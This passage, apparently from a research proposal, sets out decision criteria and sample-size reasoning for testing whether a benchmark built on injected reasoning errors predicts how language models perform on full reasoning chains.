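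| It predicts the ranking only | The predictions miss by more than 5 points, but the whole interval for the rank correlation lies above 0.5, and the score still ranks unseen models better than general ability does |
| It does not predict | The whole interval lies below 0.5, or the data rule out any useful improvement over general ability |

A fixed conversion between the two scores counts as prediction if it works for unseen families. The threshold, a correlation of 0.5, is lenient for ranking. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a benchmark that just meets it ranks the better of two models first in two out of three pairs, compared with one in two by chance.

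The repair study would help explain the result. If scores drop by about the same amount from random injections to full chains for every model, converting one score into the other should work. If the drop varies widely, at best the models' ranking will carry over to full chains. If most of the drop comes from where the errors are, designers could try injecting errors at the steps that models find hard. The cross-model study would then have to test whether the new scores better predict performance on full chains.

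With 20 models, a measured correlation between 0.07 and 0.78 would leave the question open, because the interval would include 0.5. With 60 models, this inconclusive range narrows to about 0.28 to 0.67. It is slightly wider for rank correlations.
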